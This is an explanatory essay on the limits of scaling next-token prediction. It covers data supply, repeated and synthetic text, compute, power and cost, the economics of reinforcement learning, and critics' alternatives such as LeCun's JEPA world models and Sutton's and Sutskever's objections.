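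Chess puzzles are an imperfect stand-in for reasoning. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes a 25-million-parameter network that can only solve chess puzzles, yet beat recent chess-trained language models on easy ones, apparently by matching patterns. Shen and colleagues repeated part of their study on mathematics, using checkpoints of a language model taken after 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Lower pretraining loss again predicted a better score after reinforcement learning. This result comes from a single model with 1 billion parameters, but it supports Pachocki's view that pretraining loss measures something later training can use.

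### Pages that show how to do it

If pretraining supplies the parts, some training documents must contain them. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Laura Ruis and colleagues, 2024) looked for these documents in a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens. It estimated how much training slightly more or less on each document would change the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, to a given question.

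For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematical problems, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the results of intermediate steps. The same documents tended to influence many problems of the same kind, such as finding the slope of a line, and many of these documents showed a method in a formula or in code.

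This is evidence against the idea that models look up solved problems. A missing answer might have been in the unsampled data, but the answers to factual questions did turn up in the same sample. But the influence figures are approximations, and the problems were much easier than those in the AIME. In a document that explains a method, a person has also already stated the rule, so learning it there is less impressive than working it out from examples, as Nanda and colleagues' network did with modular addition.

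*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* models mathematically how such material might become useful later. In its model, varied and well-balanced pretraining data create abilities that do not show until post-training activates them. Reinforcement learning then keeps improving with more data, as long as the tasks are not too hard to learn from.

### Why written reasoning leaves the loss unchanged

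Loss measures how well a model predicts text that somebody else wrote, so it doesn't measure how much the model gains from writing its own chain of thought. Suppose a page in the test set says "37 × 48 = 1776". The model gives the right result a probability of 5% if it has to answer at once, and 90% if it can write out the multiplication first. The page doesn't include the working, so the loss on the result is −ln 0.05, or 3.00, however much the working would have helped. Writing out the working gives the model extra passes through its layers, but it can do this only when it generates text.

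Karan and Du's experiment is the clearest example. Their sampler raised a model's score from 49.6% to 74.8% without changing its parameters, so the model's loss on any text stayed the same.

Making a model more reliable can increase its loss. If a source follows "Yesterday, the weather was" with "nice" three times in four, a perfect predictor has an expected loss of 0.56. If developers sharpen its probabilities by raising them to the fourth power, as Karan and Du did with whole answers, it outputs "nice" 99% of the time and its expected loss doubles to 1.11. This makes it a worse predictor of varied human text, but if "nice" were the correct answer to a problem, it would be right 99% of the time instead of 75%.

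Two systems with the same loss can therefore differ greatly in ability, as OpenAI's models did during the years when their base models' loss was nearly flat. Loss remains useful for comparing base models that will get the same post-training, as in the chess study. It can't rank finished systems that differ in post-training or in how long they reason, and it wouldn't reflect any progress developers make in either.

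### Dividing the credit

We can't split the credit between pretraining and reinforcement learning into percentages. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the final AIME score would fall by about half without reinforcement learning and to zero without pretraining, since a random network would never earn its first reward. The stages also strengthen each other. In the chess study, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helped more when the model had more pretraining. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go from self-play alone, but in Go even a beginner gets a useful signal, because a player chooses among at most 361 points on the board and every game ends with a winner.

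The most direct evidence for self-supervised learning comes from what base models achieve by themselves. This includes the sound solutions that Yue and colleagues found by hand and the score of 74.8% on MATH500, which involved no reward and no further training. However, Zhang and colleagues noticed that their base model often began by continuing a chat template, the format of a conversation with an assistant. This suggests its pretraining data included conversations with chatbots, so it may have learned some of its reasoning from models already trained with reinforcement learning. That would weaken the case that human writing was enough, though not the case for next-token prediction as a way of learning.

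Researchers would need to know how often the base models solve the same problems in many attempts, with someone checking the reasoning, before crediting pretraining with the results on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 or the new mathematics. They cannot work that out from the losses OpenAI published. They should be equally cautious about blaming pretraining for failures. When GPT-4o gets a school problem wrong because of an irrelevant detail, the cause may be what it learned from text, or post-training on exercises where every number mattered.

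## What could stop the scaling?

If later training mostly draws on what pretraining supplies, better systems will eventually need better base models. Under the Chinchilla formula, these take more parameters and more text, and therefore more chips, electricity and money. Claim (d), that scaling can continue, depends first on whether developers can get enough of these resources. A company might also stop well before it reaches any physical limit if it decides the resulting models aren't worth the cost.

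### How much text is there?

Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) used such figures in the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* to estimate that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is low quality. They assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of it without making their models much worse, and that training on it several times could multiply its value by up to five. This gave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

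The largest training sets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in about four years. The paper's median estimate for when the stock will be used up is 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Many developers train smaller models on more text than is compute-optimal because small models are cheaper to run. This could bring the date forward by a year. If the trend has held, the largest sets will contain over 100 trillion tokens by the end of 2026. Outsiders can't check this for OpenAI, which published its models' losses without the sizes of their training sets.

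New writing won't close the gap between the supply of training text and the demand for it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 3% a year for web text and fourfold a year for pretraining compute. The best amount of text to train on grows roughly as the square root of compute, so demand for text would double every year.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion more tokens. Using them all would delay the shortage by only a year and a half and seriously violate users' privacy. Paying ten million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce only 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

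### Using the same text again

Repeating text is cheaper. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters four times over on 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an equally large model that saw 178 billion different tokens once. From several hundred such runs, they fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text, D′, that would be worth as much as k passes through U tokens:

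D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−(k−1)/15))

| Passes through the text | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, in passes through fresh text | 1 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 16.0 |

Training on the same text four times works nearly as well as training once on four times as much text, but no amount of repetition works better than having sixteen times as much. The study also found that mixing in Python code could double the effective amount of text, even when models were tested on ordinary language.

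The formula is too optimistic about heavy repetition, because models can start to overfit, improving on the training text while getting worse on new text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs with single passes over the same text. About a quarter of the repeated runs ended with a higher loss than the single pass, which the formula doesn't allow. A token in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The number of passes at which repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, was

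R ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where D counts all training tokens, repeats included. For Llama 3 405B, with 39 tokens per parameter, this gives six or seven passes, though the models behind the formula had at most 361 million parameters.

Extra compute can't make up for a shortage of text indefinitely. Chai and Xiong's fitted curves predict that, with 500 million unique tokens, a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes over the data reaches the lowest loss. They predict that additional compute would raise the loss, however developers divide it between parameters and passes.

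Chai and Xiong used a single training recipe, and a better recipe can move the limit. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. They raised weight decay, which shrinks the parameters at every step, to about 30 times its usual strength. The loss then kept falling as models grew, towards a floor of 3.43. Averaging the outputs of many independently trained models lowered the floor to 3.27. They estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result of averaging many ever larger models.

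These floors are extrapolations to infinite compute, but some of the gain is available at practical sizes. When Kim and colleagues trained a single small model to imitate eight others, it kept 83% of the benefit of combining them. In further training on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual one did with 73 billion. But Llama 3 was trained on about 78,000 times as much text as the main experiments used. Weight decay also helped small networks to find the rule for modular arithmetic, so developers short of text might turn to training that favours rules over memorised examples. Kim and colleagues didn't test this, since they measured only loss and benchmark scores.

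### Text written by models

OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Training on such synthetic data is risky because rare patterns tend to disappear from one model to the next. Suppose a phrase occurs once in 1,000 sentences, and a model has learned its frequency exactly. If the model writes 1,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. A second model trained only on those sentences then can't learn the phrase from them, and neither can a third model trained only on the second one's output. Over several generations of models, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic.

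Villalobos and colleagues review experiments in which this happened, and others in which developers reduced the damage by using more varied data or mixing in human text. In the example, the phrase survives as long as some of the original sentences stay in the training set.

Synthetic data has worked best where a program can check it, as in mathematics, programming and games. AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic data. A checker adds information the model lacked by identifying which of its attempts were right. Unfiltered output adds nothing new about the source the model was trained to predict. Ordinary prose has no checker of this kind, and Villalobos and colleagues considered it unclear whether the method would work there.

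### Skills that few people write down

A token count also doesn't show what the text is about. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, argues that most economically important skills barely appear in existing data. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion on collecting training data. A record of how an expert handled a case shows one good course of action, but not whether the alternatives would have been worse. This makes it hard to turn such work into exercises that a program can grade. Ho puts GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on complex bioinformatics analyses at about 30%.

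Ho has a financial interest in this argument, because he left to start a company that sells such datasets. Still, the argument fits the evidence on both stages of training, since pretraining depends on what the text contains and reinforcement learning depends on answers that a program can check. GPT-6 Astra's success with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against it, but those games have fixed goals and give immediate feedback, which a scientist choosing an experiment often lacks. Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher who also thinks models are becoming more specialised, is only about 40% confident.

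### Chips, power and money

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be about 26 times as large as Llama 3 405B's. At 40% of peak speed, it would occupy around 320,000 H100 GPUs for 90 days. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in *Transformer* that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, but it also needed them to serve users and run experiments. He said tying up half of them for three months would be "pretty irresponsible". Releasing a model with a hundred times the compute every two years would require the number of chips to grow tenfold each year, which he considered unrealistic. Every three years might be feasible, but the number would still have to grow about fivefold each year.

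Assuming each GPU draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the run needs about 450 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks xAI's Colossus 2 first, with about 946 megawatts in September. Electricity therefore doesn't rule out a run of this size.

A training run that used all the web's text would be much harder to power. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 400 trillion tokens would have 20 trillion parameters and need about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Finishing in 90 days would take 16 million H100s and over 22 gigawatts, as much as 24 data centres like Colossus 2. Newer chips do more work per watt, and a longer run needs fewer chips, but electricity may still run short before text does. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that American grids were already struggling to supply data centres, and that new transmission capacity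 often takes many years to build.

Developers can spread a training run over several sites, which makes it easier to find power but doesn't change the total needed. OpenAI already had to do this for GPT-4.5 because no single cluster had enough compute, as its chief system architect explains in a conversation quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*.

Money limits a single training run less than one might expect. At Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's 2024 rental prices, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs over $1 billion and one of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP costs over $50 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* by Tom's Hardware. But the final run is only part of a model's cost. Epoch AI concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's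 compute in 2024 went to experiments, and estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on research compute that year, with $9 billion projected for 2025.

Memory chips can also be a bottleneck, because a model that generates text spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. Ho expects a shortage of computing power soon, and says Nvidia and the memory maker Micron are benefiting most from the race.

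### Did scaling stop working in 2025?

Headlines began to declare scaling dead in the autumn of 2024, and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released the following February, seemed to confirm them. It was pretrained with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input and 10 times as much for output as for GPT-4o. Yet You believes that OpenAI found it worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that summer, had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5, although its development probably took more compute in total, including experiments.

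Scaling laws predict modest, diminishing gains from each increase in compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, ten times as much compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss, and the next tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left. A disappointing product like GPT-4.5 is therefore evidence that the law has failed only if its loss is higher than the law predicts.

GPT-4.5 apparently didn't fall below the trend. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a curve to the benchmark scores of eight Llama 3 models, which Meta had released within eight months of one another, so differences in method should be small. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the scores predicted by extrapolating from GPT-4 along this curve. This is a rough test, because it applies one company's curve to another company's models. OpenAI's chart of losses offers some support, since Don't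 Worry About the Vase reads it as showing similar losses for GPT-4.5 and the much later GPT-5.5.

A shortage of chips and cheaper gains from reasoning models explain the pause better. Reasoning models were new, and companies could improve them a great deal for a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was only on hold until reasoning no longer offered such easy gains. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something in 2025 and could not have finished a much larger model in time.

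If this explanation is right, pretraining should have picked up again once new data centres opened and post-training grew more expensive. The losses in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* did fall steeply in 2026, though larger runs may account for only part of the fall. Raschka thinks some further gains may come from unglamorous decisions, such as how much code to put in the training mix.

Scaling up helps less without good methods. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers blamed less efficient algorithms.

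### Do better methods replace size?

Sara Hooker, who led a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, argues that smaller models now outperform larger ones. Chinchilla beat Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, and Claude 3.6 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4.5 in programming is a more recent example. In *‘Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans’*, a February 2026 interview with The Indian Express, she said that "just making the model bigger is done" and that post-training gives a far higher return on compute. Her company, Adaption Labs, builds systems that keep learning from use, so she too has a stake in the outcome.

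These examples show that methods matter, but they compare new small models with old large ones. If a better method halves the compute needed for a given loss, a developer can also use it to train a large model. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by such gains in efficiency.

Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.8. The consequences differ enormously across that range:

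| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in efficiency per year | 1.3-fold | 2.5-fold | 6.3-fold |
| Compute needed for the same result after three years | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/250 |
| Growth of effective compute per year, if physical compute grows fourfold | 5-fold | 10-fold | 25-fold |

An unknown share of this progress comes from learning more from each token, which would also ease the shortage of text. Multiplying the two factors is valid only if methods work as well in large models as in small ones. They are also not independent, because companies find better methods by running experiments, which take most of their compute. If the supply of chips stopped growing, efficiency would probably improve more slowly too.

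Hooker doubts that anyone would quadruple the size of a model within a year. Her doubt is about what companies will pay for, so she could be right even if a larger model would be better. OpenAI may have achieved its lower losses without much larger models, so those losses don't refute her either.

### The rising cost of reinforcement learning

Toby Ord, who questioned the shape of OpenAI's curve, argues that reinforcement learning needs far more compute for the same gain. This is partly because each attempt yields so little information. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit, and only 0.08 bits on average if the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, answers were on average more than 6,000 tokens long. Pretraining would have computed a separate loss for each of those tokens.

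A bit of information about whether an answer is right may be more useful than many bits about wording. Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning by changing about 4% of a base model's tokens, so improving its reasoning might not take much information. Reinforcement learning is still inefficient, because the model has to write all 6,000 tokens to get the reward, and generating text uses GPUs less efficiently than training on existing text does.

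Ord and Hooker can both be right, because reinforcement learning used little compute when companies began to scale it. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total compute by 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In Shen and colleagues' chess study, each tenfold increase added the same number of points, so each further point took more compute than the last. According to Transformer, Epoch AI's researchers warned in 2025 that post-training could probably not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year.

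### Is the next model worth its price?

A company has to recover the cost of a model before cheaper competitors catch up. Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to become widely available in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. In *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026), Ho says that competitors such as the Chinese company Moonshot can catch up for a fraction of the cost by distilling stronger models. He expects revenue to rise with each new model but thinks it may never match spending. Because the leading companies also borrow heavily, he thinks even a small miscalculation could ruin one.

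OpenAI's revenue has grown fast so far. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources for that figure, which is up from over $20 billion in 2025. This growth weakens the case that customers won't pay for better models, but it doesn't show that OpenAI makes a profit after paying for the next one.

Many investors accept the risk because they expect AI systems to take over AI research and improve themselves. Ho doubts this, because in his experience models are poor at proposing experiments and recognising which results matter. Companies have to commit the money before they know who is right, or how long competitors will take to match the next model.

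## Would a different way of learning do better?

Some researchers would not spend that money on larger language models. They accept that token prediction has produced useful systems, but each thinks it leaves out something essential: the physical world for Yann LeCun, a goal for Richard Sutton, an efficient way to learn for Ilya Sutskever, and the ability to invent explanations for Tom Zahavy.

### How much does text say about the world?

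LeCun left Meta after 12 years as chief AI scientist to found a company called AMI. He aims to build systems that "understand the physical world, have persistent memory, can reason" and plan (Fortune, 2025). In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports his argument that a child learns more by watching the world than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

The usual calculation behind this claim assumes that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres. If each carries one byte a second, the child has received about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes through them. The 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3 405B come to about 6 × 10¹³ bytes, half as much. But the figure of one byte a second is a guess, and most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment before. Children who are blind from birth also learn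 to reason well with almost none of this data. The comparison therefore shows that vision, like text, can supply a large amount of information, but not that reasoning requires it.

### Predicting a description instead of the data

LeCun's alternative is also self-supervised, so he disagrees with OpenAI mainly about what a network should predict. A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess details that nobody could know, such as the exact position of every blade of grass in a field. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, turns the video into lists of numbers that describe it, then predicts the missing part of that description.

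Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a model at Meta by hiding patches of a video and minimising

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖

Here x is the video with patches missing and y is the whole video. The encoder E turns x into a description. The predictor P uses that description and the positions of the missing patches, Δ, to predict the description that a second encoder, Ē, produces for those patches.

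Suppose that a ball rolls across a lawn on a windy day. The ball's next position is predictable and the movement of the grass is random. The errors below are invented:

| What the description keeps | Error on the ball | Error on the grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and grass | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ball only | 0 | – | 0 |
| Nothing | – | – | 0 |

The training rewards the encoder for dropping the grass, which is what LeCun wants. But it rewards the encoder just as much for dropping everything and giving every video the same description, a failure researchers call "collapse". A text predictor can't collapse this way because its targets are the actual tokens.

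V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse with two devices. Gradient descent adjusts E and P but not Ē, so the network can't lower its error by moving the target towards the prediction. The parameters of Ē are a running average of those of E, so the target changes slowly. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel*, which LeCun co-wrote, that theorists have only a limited understanding of why this works. They replaced both devices with a single penalty, which pushes the descriptions of different frames to spread out in a bell curve. To compute it, they project the descriptions onto 1,024 random directions and measure how far each projection is from a bell curve. If every frame had the same description, each projection would be a single spike, and the penalty would be large. Their model has only 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. It did well on simple simulated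 tasks such as pushing a block into place.

A JEPA's loss is harder to interpret than a language model's. It can fall because the network predicts better or because the encoder has discarded more information, so researchers can't use it to rank models as OpenAI does with perplexity. The compression argument doesn't apply to JEPAs either, because nobody can reconstruct a video from a description that leaves out details such as the grass.

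### From internet video to a robot arm

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its movements. Nobody had marked which attempts succeeded. The new predictor takes a description of the scene and a possible movement, and predicts the description of the scene after that movement.

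To use it, the researchers give the robot a picture of the goal. The program tries out many movements in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result comes closest to the description of the goal. The robot makes that movement, looks again and replans. The researchers tested this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training video, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements:

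| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

The researchers also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a model that generates video. In one laboratory, V-JEPA 2 moved the cup to its new place in 80% of trials, and Cosmos never did. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds. This supports LeCun's view that predicting pixels wastes effort. But because Cosmos was so slow, the researchers tested only a tenth as many possible movements with it, which may explain some of the gap in success rates.

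These are simple tasks, and the robot had help. To move an object, it was given pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal, and the researchers tried several camera positions before they found one that worked. V-JEPA 2 also learned less efficiently than a child. It trained on a million hours of video, which is more than sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake.

A newer version shows that an encoder can throw away too much. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) found that V-JEPA 2's descriptions recorded poorly where things were. The training had scored only the hidden patches, so it didn't reward the network for keeping local detail about the visible ones. After the researchers scored both, among other changes, the robot grasped a cup in eight of ten tasks, up from six, but in only seven when it planned a single step ahead. Its success at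 moving a cup stayed at eight out of ten.

### One step ahead

Wang, Cai and Hong (2026) object in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* that a network trained to predict one next description learns only an average. If a ball hits a post and bounces left or right equally often, the average of the two paths goes straight through the post, but a planner needs to know both possible paths.

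They worked out the consequences for a number that follows x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + noise. A network that has learned the factor 0.9 perfectly still has an expected squared error, K steps ahead, of

σ² (1 − 0.9²ᴷ) / (1 − 0.9²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. In their test the error was 0.998 after one step and 5.10 after sixteen. Training on eight steps at a time did not reduce it, because the noise really is unpredictable. In this simple case, a program could measure the noise and add a random amount at every step, which would give it a realistic range of futures.

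Without the added noise, repeating the prediction is sure to give the right average only if the rule is a straight line. Suppose instead that each number is the square of the last plus noise with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Starting from 0, the network predicts 0 for the next step and 0 for the one after. But the noise moves the first of these numbers away from 0, and the average of its square equals the variance of the noise, so the true average after two steps is 1.

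The paper consists of theorems and tests on synthetic data, and it mainly addresses a method for time series. V-JEPA 2's robot predictor limits its errors by looking at several earlier frames, training partly on two-step predictions and replanning after every movement, but Assran and colleagues concede that errors still build up over longer plans. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that a JEPA can represent several futures by taking an extra input and making a different prediction for each value of that input. *VJEPA* (2026) goes further by learning a probability distribution over future descriptions, but according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), researchers have studied it only in theory and in toy experiments.

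Token prediction does better here. A language model assigns a probability to "left" and a probability to "right", and when it generates text, it picks one and continues from there. If its next-token probabilities are correct, then by the chain rule its probabilities for whole texts are correct too.

### Predicting the video itself

Many companies still train models to generate video. In 2024, Kang and colleagues tested whether such models learn physical laws, using simulated shapes that moved and collided as those laws predict. The models predicted motion accurately within the range of speeds and sizes in their training data. Outside that range, they imitated the nearest training example, and making the models larger did not fix this. When all the balls in training were red and all the squares were blue, a model shown a blue ball turned it into a blue square, because it matched colour before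 shape.

A year later, researchers at Google DeepMind claimed that the company's video generator Veo 3 could find the edges of objects, solve simple mazes and complete symmetrical patterns, although nobody had trained it specifically for these tasks. This looks more like general skill than imitation, but outsiders can't check how many mazes the training videos contained. The service also rewrites requests with a language model, which may have solved some of the problems.

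The companies' more recent figures need similar care. Odyssey reported that its Odyssey-3 Pro model scored 66.1 on Physics-IQ Verified, a test of physical behaviour. Inc. Russia explains that this score came from one run in which a program picked the best of eight videos for each task, while the test's rules require four runs for a record. Without the selection, the model averaged 63.4 over four runs. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) announces a generative model that improves with training compute, as language models do, but this is also the company's own claim.

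The two approaches can also be combined. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) describes a model from Abu Dhabi that predicts changes in an internal description and then reconstructs the video from it. Researchers can compare the reconstructed video with what really happened, so a description that was the same for every video would fail. The drawback is that the model must again reproduce visual details such as grass.

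### A goal of its own

Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to learning by predicting recordings of what has already happened, which is how both LeCun's method and language models are pretrained. Their predictions during this training change nothing. Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that language models predict what a person would say, not what would happen in the world as a result. He also argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so the model has no standard for correcting itself.

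In the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto described a method called temporal difference learning, in which an agent learns how much reward to expect from each situation:

V(s) ← V(s) + α (r + V(s′) − V(s))

V(s) is the expected reward from situation s, s′ is the next situation, r is any reward received on the way, and α sets how fast the estimate changes. If a chess program estimates a 60% chance of winning, makes a move and then estimates only 40%, it lowers its estimate for the earlier position, to 58% if α = 0.1. The program learns from the consequences of its own move, without being told which move an expert would have made. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that researchers later found the same algorithm at work in the brain's dopamine system.

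Sutton's description fits base models but not the systems people use, since reinforcement learning gives those a goal and rewards them for reaching it. Adding this step could be taken as a concession that he was right about prediction, but trial and error on long answers needs a model that has already learned from text. Two parts of his objection remain. Most of these rewards come from exercises a program can grade, and companies usually stop changing a model's parameters before they release it. A released model can keep notes on a failed attempt, but the failure doesn't change its network as it would change a person.

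Defenders of scaling often cite Sutton's own essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that use a lot of computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. But Sutton counts text as human knowledge, so by his argument, systems that learn from their own experience should eventually overtake systems that learn from human text.

### Learning from less

Sutskever thinks the main problem is generalisation. He compares current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while a more talented student practises for 100 hours and has the better career. He describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and says that now "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as quoted by Transformer. He has not published the principle he hopes to find.

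The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on as much text as a child encounters, estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many. The ratio is similar for driving. Florida requires 50 hours of supervised practice for a licence, perhaps 1,500 miles, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation.

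Both comparisons are somewhat too favorable to people. A new driver has already spent 16 years learning how objects and other people move. Llama can discuss law, chemistry and programming in several languages, which a 13-year-old can't. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that pretraining lies somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because a network starts with random parameters and a child does not. If he is right, it is fairer to compare a child's learning with a trained model's learning from a prompt, which often takes only a few examples.

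Sutskever has a good answer to this. Evolution could have prepared people for seeing and walking, but not for algebra or programming, which are far too recent. People learn these quickly too, so they must have a better general method of learning. Evolution may have produced that method as well, but researchers would still have to discover what it is. So far, better training recipes have closed only a little of the gap between models and people. Kim and colleagues' method, for example, cut the text needed by about a factor of five.

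### Inventing a cause

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a narrower objection. According to The Decoder's summary of his position paper *LLMs can't jump*, language models are good at deduction, which draws conclusions from known facts, and at induction, which extends a pattern. He thinks they fail at creative abduction, which means inventing a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

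Two problems in astronomy illustrate the difference. In the 19th century Uranus strayed from its predicted path, and astronomers correctly inferred an unseen planet, Neptune. Mercury strayed too, and they proposed another planet, which did not exist. Newton's law of gravity was slightly wrong, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit by describing gravity as the curvature of space-time. A model trained only on text written before Einstein's theory could easily suggest another planet, because it would have read about Neptune, but nothing it had read would describe gravity as curved space-time.

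The networks that predicted orbits without computing forces are consistent with Zahavy's view, but they were small and had only coordinates to learn from. The new mathematical proofs don't refute it, because a proof can be original and still follow from accepted axioms. GPT-6 Astra's success at working out unfamiliar games comes closer to refuting it, although the hidden rules of a game are usually simpler than a new physical theory. Researchers could test the claim more directly by training a model only on text from before a discovery and giving it the evidence that puzzled scientists at the time. The shortage of text would make this difficult, because far less survives from before 1915 than today's models need.

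Zahavy's remedy is a world model that can show what would happen if someone acted differently, so that a system could try out explanations. He expects language models to remain an important part of such a system.

### The critics' record

Sam Altman thinks the critics have been wrong too often. In a talk at Stanford, reported in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he said researchers had been too confident about what scaling could not do. He accepted that world models matter for robotics, but argued that language models can find new knowledge, citing an OpenAI model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture. According to The Decoder, Amodei has made similar remarks.

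Some of the critics' predictions failed. In 2022 LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it from text. Language models were answering such questions within about a year. The example had become famous by then, so later models may have been trained on the answer, but they also handle many similar cases.

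LeCun also argued that errors build up as a model writes. If each token had a 1% chance of ruining the answer, a model would almost never get an answer of 6,000 tokens right. But the small model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment wrote answers longer than that and, after reinforcement learning, solved about a fifth of its competition problems on the first attempt. Models must therefore make fatal errors much less often than once in 100 tokens, or be able to correct them.

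This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says language models will never do a particular task. It is weaker evidence for token prediction itself, since reinforcement learning contributed to many of the later successes. Altman concedes that on very long tasks that need good judgment, language models "seem much worse than people". Rewards come late in those tasks and few written examples show the whole process, so Sutton and Sutskever would expect the present method to do worst on them.
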